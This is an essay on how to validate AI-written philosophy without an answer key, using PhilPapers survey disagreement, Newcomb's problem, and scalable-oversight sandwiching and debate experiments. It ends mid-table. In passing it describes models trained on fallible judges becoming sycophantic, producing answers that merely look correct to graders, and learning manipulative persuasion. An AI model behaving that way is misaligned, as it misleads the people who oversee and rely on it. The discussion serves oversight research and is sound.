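# Using disagreement among expert philosophers to validate AI philosophy

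## Why AI philosophy has no answer key

Validating an AI system's output means finding out whether it is good enough to rely on. Any measurement that helps decide this, such as a test score, a grade or a panel's vote, is a validation signal. Such signals are hard to find in philosophy. No experiment settles whether people have free will or whether a machine could be conscious, and professional philosophers disagree about both questions. AI systems still write philosophy, and the people who build and use them need some way to tell the good from the bad.

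Suppose an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, can accept or reject it, so the evaluator doesn't need to be a better mathematician than the AI or even follow the proof. Now suppose the AI proposes that a certain chemical causes cancer. Testing this takes longer and the results are noisy, but whether tumors appear doesn't depend on what toxicologists expected. Finally, suppose the AI argues that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, is the correct moral theory. An evaluator can check the essay for contradictions and factual mistakes, but evaluating it any further requires more philosophy.

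In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like the one about utilitarianism "conceptual". A conceptual question has no ground truth (independently established correct answer) that anyone can realistically access, and no widely accepted method for resolving it, though people can make progress by debating arguments. Whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring numbers into primes is unsolved, but Cooper and colleagues count this question as non-conceptual because mathematicians agree on what an answer would look like.

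Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a similar line based on how people evaluate research. Sometimes they check whether a number goes up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments and mathematics constrain their judgment. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, speculation about the long-run future and some political debate, they think, argue and come to a view without being shown the right answer. Even relativity, an enormous conceptual breakthrough, falls outside this last category because physicists could test it.

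### The missing feedback

Philosophy may be even harder to evaluate than the rest of conceptual research. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues this by comparing philosophy with forecasting. A reader in 2025 could not check a forecast about 2027, but could grade older forecasts or forecasts about next month. Similarly, an evaluator of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy, can look at how such arguments held up in lower-stakes deployments. In both fields, evaluators eventually learn the answers and build up a record of which people and methods to trust.

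In philosophy, and especially in ethics, evaluators never find out which answers are correct. They can learn how opinion changes over time and where philosophers come to agree, but Carlsmith points out that whether those philosophers are right is a separate question.

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how badly a whole field can judge, and credits the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 with forcing physicists to give the aether up. A panel of physicists in 1880 would have marked down an AI that denied the aether, and within a few decades everybody would have known that the panel was wrong. If a panel of philosophers makes the same kind of mistake, no comparable experiment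 will reveal it.

All this is compatible with people knowing a good deal of philosophy, but a validator must also be able to tell which of two disagreeing philosophers has that knowledge. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, observes that people know many things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Philosophers today also plausibly know that logical positivism, which held that a claim has meaning only if experience or logic can settle it, is false. But Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how confident a person woken from sleep should be that a coin landed heads, and then invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example.

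Bentham's Bulldog relays a proposal by Carl Shulman to validate methods instead of answers. Developers would build several very capable AIs that reason by different rules, find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those rules on philosophy. This might work, but it assumes that the habits that make for good forecasting and good physics also make for good ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics might depend on having the right starting intuitions instead. Nobody could test the assumption directly without already having the answers to ethical questions.

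Some philosophical questions may also have no objectively correct answer. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously enough to speak of "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection, rather than correct philosophy. By that standard, human opinion is closer to what an evaluator wants to measure, but it is still not the same thing. What philosophers say in a survey this year can differ from what they would say after long reflection, and different philosophers might reach different conclusions even then.

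### Panels and scalable oversight

An expert panel is a group of professional philosophers whose answers or grades an evaluator collects to judge an AI's output. It is the natural substitute for a proof checker, but it has a weakness that would remain even if the philosophers agreed. Readers of a human colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get things right. Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence is harder to get with an AI, so readers have to rely more on the text itself.

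Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge reliably unaided. For example, an evaluator might split a hard judgment into easier ones, or have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions: the effective use of limited human oversight in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). It reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

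Scalable oversight still needs an answer key, at least while researchers are testing whether a method works. To test whether debate helps an ignorant judge, researchers have the judge decide a question whose answer the researchers already know. Sandwiching experiments also need an answer key, because experts check how well non-experts supervised a more capable model. If the topic is philosophy, the experts doing the checking disagree with each other.

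### Newcomb's problem

To compare the options, suppose a user asks an AI what to do in Newcomb's problem, and the AI replies with an essay.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Nozick restated it in a letter that makes up most of Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only Box 2. If the being predicted that the agent would take only Box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that the agent would take both, or would leave the choice to some random event, it left Box 2 empty. The agent knows all of this and chooses after the being has made its prediction and set up the boxes.

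| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box is a calculation. Let p be the probability that the being predicted correctly, whichever choice the agent makes. Then the expected winnings are:

- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

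Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever p, the predictor's accuracy, is above 0.5005, as many of Gardner's readers worked out. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already either in Box 2 or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. The agent is $1,000 better off either way, so two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing. The expected values also differ by $1,000. Let q be the probability that the million is already in Box 2. Because the choice has no influence on q, taking only Box 2 has an expected value of 1,000,000q, and taking both boxes has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000.

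Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The dispute is over which probability a rational agent should use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that one performs the act, so it counts the act as evidence about the boxes. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can cause.

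Nozick's parallel case shows why the causal side is appealing. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he might reason that he should choose baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot change who his father is. The choice of boxes seems no different. But Nozick warns against resting too much on the parallel, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

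One-boxers reply that they end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

An experiment would not settle whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that Newcomb scenarios need nothing fantastic, provided the predictor only has to be good enough for evidential decision theory to favor one box. If somebody staged the game a thousand times with a good predictor, the one-boxers would make far more money on average. Both camps already expect that, so the result would give neither a reason to change its mind. Neal goes on to defend two-boxing by argument.

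As Neal says, there is still no consensus on Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both, while the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39 percent favored two boxes and 31 percent favored one.

### Four things an evaluator could score

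Say the AI's essay recommends taking both boxes, on the strength of the dominance argument. What should an evaluator grade?

The simplest thing to grade is the verdict, such as "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem. The only available answer key is the panel's majority view, or its most common view if there is no majority. If the panel favors two boxes, an evaluator using this key gives full marks to the words "two boxes" alone and none to an essay for one box, however well argued.

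Alternatively, the evaluator could set aside who is right and measure how closely the AI's answer matches the spread of expert opinion. The AI would have to state probabilities, or predict what share of philosophers holds each view, because an essay with a single conclusion can't be compared with the real shares. This test is well defined, but a competent pollster with no view on Newcomb's problem could pass it. Agreement is easy to measure without knowing who is right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for example, measures how similar two language models are by counting how often they choose the same answer to a set of Newcomb-like questions, some of them labeled as questions of "attitude". Two models that answered at random would agree about 34 percent of the time. A higher figure would show that the models are alike, but both could be giving the same wrong answers.

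Graders can also judge an essay by the quality of its argument. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments on philosophical issues are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Many of Gardner's one-boxing correspondents treated the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this is too simple, because defenders of the argument fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think they should take both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers can both see the flaw in an essay that repeats the correspondents' mistake. Bentham's Bulldog would have philosophers grade AIs this way, for competence rather than agreement. But excellent essays for one-boxing and for two-boxing can both earn top marks, so the grades don't show which choice is right.

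Lastly, an evaluator could test whether the essay changes readers' minds by giving it to some philosophers but not others, then asking both groups about the boxes and comparing their answers. Informed readers make this a demanding test because they have known the dominance argument for years, so a polished restatement should change few of their minds, though a consideration new to them might change more. But people also change their minds for bad reasons, and a shift in opinion doesn't show which reasons caused it.

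### Why the choice matters

The lack of an answer key is urgent because people already take AI philosophy seriously. Carlsmith reports finding current models helpful in thinking through conceptual questions, and rates them above most smart undergraduates at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog also places them above most undergraduates, but below doctoral students. Both ratings are personal impressions rather than measurements. Researchers are also working to make models better at philosophy. Cooper and colleagues collected arguments for that purpose on decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and other topics.

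AIs may also face some of these questions in their own decisions. Two players who think alike and must each decide whether to cooperate face a Newcomb problem, because each player's choice is evidence about the other's without causing it. People are rarely in this situation, but it is ordinary for two copies of the same model. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs with the wrong approach to decision theory could do catastrophic damage in conflicts and negotiations.

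The choice of evaluation signal matters most when the signal is used for training. Developers can train a model directly on an evaluation signal, as Carlsmith notes, and the grades then shape what the model writes next. One familiar result is sycophancy, in which a model produces answers that match the biases of whoever is grading it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a less visible result. Where human judgment is systematically flawed, training on human feedback teaches a model to produce answers that look correct to its judges, and the remaining errors are the ones those judges are least likely to catch. Their subject is AI safety research, but the same problem can arise wherever judges are fallible and their mistakes are not corrected later, and both conditions hold in philosophy.

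Each of the four signals would teach the model that wrote the Newcomb essay something different. A model graded on its verdict learns to recommend whatever the panel favors, and with opinion as close as 39 to 31, a somewhat different panel would have taught it the opposite. A model rewarded for matching the spread of opinion gets nothing for an argument no philosopher has thought of. A model graded on its arguments could be rewarded for a new one, if the graders can recognize it. A model rewarded for changing minds will learn to do so, whether by good reasons or by other means. To penalize the other means, a developer would have to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which Carlsmith counts among the questions philosophers have not yet worked out.

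## What the PhilPapers surveys show about expert disagreement

The 39 and 31 percent for Newcomb's problem come from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in October and November 2020. PhilPapers is an online index of philosophical research. The survey repeated the 30 questions of an earlier one from 2009 and added 70 more. Evaluators can often look up in the survey what a panel of philosophers would say about an AI's verdict. For each question, it also provides a ready-made reference distribution, meaning the share of a defined group of experts who hold each answer.

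### How the survey works

The editors invited 7,685 philosophers. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand, they invited the regular faculty of every philosophy department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members. Elsewhere they invited only philosophers who had published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey.

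Every respondent got 40 main questions and a random ten of the 60 additional ones, and could then answer the rest. The questions are terse, for example "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the headline percentages add the two, so a philosopher who is firmly committed to moral realism counts the same as one who finds it slightly more plausible than not.

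Respondents could also endorse more than one answer. An "inclusive" count includes everyone who endorsed an answer, while an "exclusive" count includes only those who endorsed no other. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists support for virtue ethics as 37.0 percent on the inclusive count and 25.0 percent on the exclusive one. People who rejected the options, found the question unclear or had no opinion appear under "other".

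The percentages exclude respondents who skipped a question or said they were not familiar enough with it. This makes little difference on most of the main questions, but on Newcomb's problem it excludes 714 of the 1,785 respondents. Two-boxers are 39.0 percent of the remaining 1,071 and 23.4 percent of all respondents.

The table gives inclusive percentages for ten of the main questions. The first column paraphrases the questions because the survey mostly used bare labels.

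| Question | Accept or lean toward | Other | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Non-skeptical realism (yes) 79.5%, idealism (the world depends on minds) 6.6%, skepticism 5.4% | 9.8% | 1,764 |
| Would you enter a machine that simulates a wonderful life? | No 76.9%, yes 13.3% | 9.7% | 1,642 |
| Does God exist? | Atheism 66.9%, theism 18.9% | 14.0% | 1,770 |
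| Are there objective moral facts? | Moral realism (yes) 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% | 11.8% | 1,719 |
| Do people have free will, and could they have it if prior causes fixed every choice? | Compatibilism (they could) 59.2%, libertarianism (they have it, but then they could not) 18.8%, no free will 11.2% | 11.4% | 1,758 |
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | 15.9% | 1,733 |
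| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both 48.0%, only products 26.5%, neither 18.4% | 9.9% | 1,764 |
| Would you survive a teletransporter that rebuilt you from new matter? | Death 40.1%, survival 35.2% | 24.8% | 1,575 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2% | 30.2% | 1,071 |
| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics (character) 37.0%, deontology (duties) 32.1%, consequentialism (outcomes) 30.6% | 18.2% | 1,741 |

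Of the 40 main questions, the one about the external world produced the most agreement. One question asked respondents to rate each philosophical method separately, and the other 39 asked them to choose between answers. More than half of the people answering endorsed the same answer, and no other, on only 16 of those 39. An evaluator who wants to grade by majority view has no majority to use on the remaining 23.

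### Measuring a split with entropy

The table shows that philosophers disagree more about Newcomb's problem than about the external world, but how much more? Entropy gives a number. It measures how hard it is to predict the answer of a randomly chosen respondent:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of respondents who gave answer i, and entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer. With k possible answers, it is highest, at log₂ k, when each answer gets an equal share of respondents.

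The shares must add up to 1, so the entropy calculation uses exclusive counts, which put people who endorsed several answers under "other". This changes the results for Newcomb's problem only slightly, to 30.7 percent for one box, 38.5 percent for two boxes and 30.8 percent for other. The entropy is 0.523 + 0.530 + 0.523 = 1.58 bits, and the maximum for three answers is 1.585. Someone who has memorized the survey result can therefore guess an individual philosopher's answer barely better than someone who has never seen it.

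For the external world, the exclusive shares are 78.2 percent for realism, 5.4 for idealism, 4.8 for skepticism and 11.6 for other. The entropy of this split is 1.08 bits, about 54 percent of the 2 bits that an even split among four answers would give. For Newcomb's problem, the entropy is over 99 percent of its maximum.

The question about the external world gets more than half of the maximum despite its 78 percent majority, partly because the formula treats "other" as one more position. Without "other", it falls to 0.63 bits of a possible 1.585, or 40 percent, while Newcomb's problem stays at 99 percent of its maximum. How one treats the undecided can therefore affect the measured size of smaller disagreements, but not of the one about Newcomb's problem.

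### Who answered

More than three quarters of the invited philosophers did not complete the survey. If their views differ from those of the philosophers who did, the percentages do not accurately describe the profession.

The editors compared respondents with the full list of invitees to check whether the sample was representative. Philosophers who publish mainly in metaphysics and epistemology, the study of what exists and what people can know, were about 1.5 times as common among respondents as in the target population. Those who work mainly on particular philosophical traditions were about half as common as in that population, and women were also underrepresented. The editors then recalculated the results, giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

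The corrections are mostly small. Each of the main results changes by less than four percentage points, and two-boxing keeps its lead. Among the additional questions, the share who think true contradictions are impossible falls from 54 to 45 percent, the largest correction in the survey. But reweighting can only fix imbalances in traits that the editors could observe, here field and gender. If two-boxers in every field are more likely to respond than one-boxers, the corrected figures will still overstate two-boxing.

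The additional questions are also subject to what the editors call enthusiast bias. Each went to a random sixth of the respondents, but the published totals also include everyone who volunteered to answer more. When asked whether they would choose immortality, 43 percent of all respondents to the question said yes and 40 percent said no. Among those who were randomly assigned the question, 37 percent said yes and 44 percent said no. On this question, an evaluator who took the most popular answer from the published total would mark an AI wrong for agreeing with the randomly assigned group.

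### Disagreement with a structure

Philosophers' answers to some questions are related to their answers to others. The editors coded answers from −2 (rejection) to 2 (acceptance) and calculated correlations, which run from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). Physicalism about the mind correlates at 0.62 with naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should be continuous with science. Theism correlates at −0.52 with physicalism and at 0.45 with libertarianism about free will.

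The correlation of 0.45 between theism and libertarianism on PhilPapers' *Free will* page reflects a large difference between two groups. Of 314 theists, 167 (53 percent) accept or lean toward libertarianism, compared with 134 (11 percent) of the 1,217 respondents on the other side of the God question. The overall figure of 19 percent describes neither group. Showing the difference requires the joint distribution, which records how the same people answered several questions.

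The survey answers suggest that philosophers form many small clusters of opinion rather than two camps or one group with a shared doctrine. The editors tested for two camps with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of answers along which respondents differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. If there were two camps, a single component would account for most of the variation, but the first accounts for 12.3 percent and the second for 8.8 percent. The first seems to combine realism, especially about morality, with the view that reason can yield knowledge without experience. The second is harder to label but may reflect a science-friendly outlook. Theism predicts other answers about as well as any single view in the survey, yet it explains only 3.5 percent of their variance. These numbers depend heavily on which questions the editors happened to ask.

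Philosophers' views also differ by specialization. The largest gap is in the philosophy of religion, where 78 percent of specialists accept or lean toward theism, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers (both figures exclude "other" answers). An evaluator would therefore find that most experts favor atheism if they sampled the whole profession, but theism if they sampled only these specialists.

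Decision theorists favor the same answer to Newcomb's problem as philosophers overall, but by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the data down by field, reports that 73 percent of decision theorists favor taking both boxes and 21 percent favor taking one. The sample included only 48 decision theorists, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the lead is large.

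Specialists have spent longer on the arguments, which is a reason to give their views more weight if the arguments are what moved them. But people who already believe in God are presumably more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, in which case the 78 percent figure mostly reflects who chooses the field. The survey cannot separate these explanations, as its editors acknowledge. Selection by prior belief seems less likely in decision theory, since few people choose a career because of a firm view on Newcomb's problem. But decision theorists learn the subject from other decision theorists, and shared training could produce agreement whether or not the view is correct.

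The blog post favors one-boxing, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", and ranks the other fields by how far they avoid the same mistake. A two-boxer could use the same table to argue that competence in decision theory leads people to two-box. The table can show which specialists to trust only if the right answer is already known.

### What a percentage can hide

In the PhilPapers survey, 33.5 percent of philosophers favor rationalism over empiricism, but an evaluator who checks an AI's defense of rationalism against that figure can't be sure what those philosophers believe. A textbook might define rationalism as the view that people can know some things without relying on experience. But 72.8 percent of respondents accept such knowledge when asked about it directly, so most of those who accept it cannot be using that definition. In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers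 Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that the two labels have no agreed meaning, and suggest reading the answers as identification with one of two ill-defined camps. They say much the same about "naturalism".

Bourget and Chalmers tried longer questions, but found that any explanation of a position tended to favor one side and that each clarification called for another. They also expected people to report the results under short labels anyway. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the questions short in a survey of the profession. They are weaker when the survey is used to grade an essay, because the essay will specify which version of the view it defends.

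Other questions force a choice that many philosophers would not make. Respondents often complained that the options were neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and Bourget and Chalmers agree in *Editors' thoughts*. The survey did let people combine answers or write in their own, but the editors admit that not everyone noticed. In normative ethics, about 15 percent endorsed a combination, and another 31 people wrote in "pluralism". Some pluralists are therefore counted under two or three theories, and others only under "other". An AI that argued for a mixture of duties and good outcomes would have real support in the profession, but the table has no row for that view.

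"Other" also lumps together people with quite different attitudes. On free will it covers 13.5 percent of respondents on the exclusive count:

- 4.6 percent are undecided
- 2.6 percent hold an alternative view
- 2.5 percent find the question too unclear to answer
- 2.2 percent combine views
- 1.0 percent think there is no fact of the matter
- 0.7 percent gave some other response

On the Sleeping Beauty problem, 40 percent of those who answered are undecided, more than favor either of the two standard solutions. If an AI picks one of the listed answers, respondents who reject the question disagree with it but undecided respondents do not, even though neither group picked a listed answer.

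Majorities can conceal disagreement too. Moral realism has 62.1 percent support, but on a further question about what kind of thing morality is, about 32 percent favor naturalist realism, which holds that moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27 percent favor non-naturalism, which denies it. The realist majority therefore consists largely of people who hold two contradictory positions. This makes it less useful as an answer key than it looks, because an AI that wrote a paper defending either position would agree with the majority about realism but only a minority about what kind of thing morality is.

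The order of the questions can affect respondents' answers. The survey included two cases about a runaway trolley. In one, the agent can divert the trolley from five people onto one. In the other, the footbridge case, the agent can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Among respondents who took a side, the share who would divert the trolley was 89 or 78 percent, depending on which case they saw first. Such a large effect seems to be unusual. The editors checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions and found only one other effect of comparable statistical strength, which had no obvious explanation.

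The survey is also limited by its focus on analytic philosophy, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities. About 80 percent of respondents identify with that tradition, and almost all the questions come from it. The editors say they looked for questions from elsewhere but found few that enough of their target group would recognize. Respondents from other traditions reported feeling alienated, and Bourget and Chalmers apologize for this. *where the light is better*, an essay in The Point, introduces the survey with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because he can see better there. The joke fits the selection of questions, because the survey asks about disputes that have familiar names and a short list of answers. An AI doing original philosophy may well be working on something else.

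### Whether the results are evidence about the truth

The 2020 survey is still the latest that PhilPapers lists, although Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, has mentioned a narrower study of consensus in ethics. For most questions the survey's age probably matters little, because opinion moved only slightly between 2009 and 2020. Questions about AI are an exception. In 2020, 3.4 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that some current AI systems are conscious, and 82.4 percent rejected or leaned against it. They were judging the systems of autumn 2020, so neither figure measures opinion about the systems of 2026.

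Even if a survey reached every philosopher and asked perfectly clear questions, its results might not be good evidence about who is right. Writing about the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers call survey votes "likely to be a poor guide to philosophical truth". They defend the project as sociology. Philosophers constantly make claims about what other philosophers think, for instance when deciding which views they can take for granted, and these claims are often wrong.

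"Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey" says that if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, then what philosophers believe is some guide to what is true. It does not claim that the survey results are such a guide, because it considers it unclear whether philosophy has this tendency. An evaluator who marks an AI wrong for disagreeing with the majority is assuming that it does, and needs evidence for that from outside the survey.

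## Sandwiching experiments when the experts are divided

Evaluators can use a survey to learn what philosophers think of a verdict, but not to find out whether people can supervise an AI that knows more philosophy than they do. Sandwiching experiments were designed for this kind of question. Non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts then check how well they did. The name refers to the model's position, above the non-experts in ability and below the experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

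Philosophy seems suited to sandwiching experiments. If current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, as Bentham's Bulldog judges, undergraduates could serve as the non-experts and professional philosophers as the experts. The problem arises when the philosophers have to check the result.

### How the experiment runs

Bowman and colleagues explain the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. A group of people with no medical training tries to get only sound advice from it. They can prompt the model in many ways, retrain it, or accept only the answers it gives consistently, but they are not allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature.

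In the inner loop, the non-experts try a method, check the model's behavior, and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts join only at this point, to review the model's behavior and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the supervision method and repeat the inner loop and the expert review. They finish by judging whether any method of the type they are studying is good enough, how often it fails, and how much harm the failures would do.

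Sandwiching experiments aim to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with nobody to correct them. Everyone will be in that position once models outperform the best experts.

One simple way to express success is as the share of a gap that the method closes. Let U be the accuracy of unaided non-experts, A their accuracy when they use the method, and E the accuracy of experts. Then the share is

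(A − U) / (E − U)

A value of 0 means the method made no difference, and a value of 1 means it brought non-experts up to the experts' level.

### The first results

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer labels in place of the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on specialized subjects. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and limited participants to five minutes per question so that they couldn't read the whole story.

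| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Non-experts with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By the formula above, individual participants closed 55 percent of the gap on MMLU and 63 percent on QuALITY just by talking to a chatbot. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person did too well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would not happen in a real inner loop. And participants noticed that the model was less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, than on questions of fact, which matters here because philosophy has many questions of interpretation.

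In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 2022 data and found an explanation for part of the gain that involves no skill at judging the model's reasoning. A person could have beaten both the model and their own unaided score by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. On MMLU, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were also less likely to answer correctly.

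They then ran two studies on questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, of which the model itself got exactly three right. After talking to the model, participants were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not help overall, although in an exploratory analysis it did help on the questions the model got wrong.

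In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from the model, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also got a model-written list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73 percent.

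Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A person who finds support for one claim in an answer may become more confident in the whole answer. The studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact figures don't apply to the models of 2026, but confirmation bias is a human tendency that doesn't depend on the model.

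The researchers could detect this bias only because they had an answer key. Suppose a student reads an AI's essay arguing for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, searches online for 20 minutes and becomes more convinced. The student may have learned something, or may have looked for support and found it. Without an answer key, researchers can't tell which from the rise in confidence.

### Contested claims with known answers

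More recent experiments still need an answer key. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to website design, where the right result depends on what the user wants. Their system breaks a vague request into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options at each one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the specification, it satisfied 55 percent of the user's requirements with this system, compared with 36 percent with ordinary conversation. But a language model played most of the users, and the researchers had written down each user's wishes in advance, whereas no such record exists of the right answer to a philosophical question.

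Debate between two AIs in front of a less capable judge looks more promising for philosophy, since philosophers already argue opposite sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests it on 121 claims about COVID-19, with judges who held opposing beliefs. These claims divided the public, but experts had labeled each one after checking it against scientific articles.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false claim in each pair. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not improve.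 Debate can apparently help people correct false beliefs, although 57.6 percent is not far above chance.

With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges deliberate. When the judges on a panel were alike, a lone dissenter who was right gave way more often than one who was wrong. An observer without the answers would have seen the panel reach agreement but couldn't have told whether the dissenter had been right.

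The same group had earlier tried debate on questions with no known answers, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and AI judges. They could not calculate accuracy, so they measured how often each side won and how good its arguments were. Models won more often when they defended the position they had favored beforehand. But in direct comparisons, another model rated their arguments higher when they argued against that position. If persuasiveness and argument quality both tracked the truth, they should have favored the same side, and the experiment offers no way to tell which measure to trust.

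### The two jobs of the expert

In a sandwiching experiment, experts determine the right answer, which researchers need to calculate any of the accuracies in the formula. Experts also set the upper limit of performance, E, because Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as the best supervision anyone can give the model.

The first job fails on Newcomb's problem. Among philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey who picked exactly one of the two answers, 56 percent chose two boxes and 44 percent chose one. Suppose one of these philosophers, chosen at random, decides which answer counts as correct. A second philosopher chosen at random will agree with the first with probability 0.56² + 0.44², or about 51 percent. A novice tossing a coin will agree 50 percent of the time. The gap between novice and expert, E − U, is therefore about one percentage point, which leaves a method of supervision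 almost no gap to close.

The researcher could instead count the most popular answer as correct. Philosophers would then score 56 percent on average, while a novice who has memorized the answer "two boxes" would score 100 percent. So the upper limit also fails if it means the highest rate of correct verdicts.

But expert performance can still serve as the upper limit on other tasks. A decision theorist knows what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem and can recognize a misreading of Nozick, whether they would take one box or two. Researchers could therefore restrict the answer key to questions on which experts agree. Or they could drop the key and measure how closely assisted novices come to resemble experts, either in their verdicts or in how they grade arguments.

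Whichever they choose, they should borrow a precaution from Recchia and colleagues and compare the assisted novices with novices who simply copy the AI. Otherwise a good result may only show that the AI is good and that people trust it.

### Asking only what the experts agree on

For the first redesign, researchers would break the AI's essay on Newcomb's problem into small questions and put them to philosophers from both camps. They would keep a question only if, say, nine out of ten philosophers in each camp gave the same answer. Novices would then answer the surviving questions with help from the AI. The questions might look like this:

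| Type of question | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Both boxes together pay $1,000 more whatever the being predicted. Does it follow that a rational agent takes both? | Only with a further premise, such as that one should take the option that pays more in every case one cannot influence |
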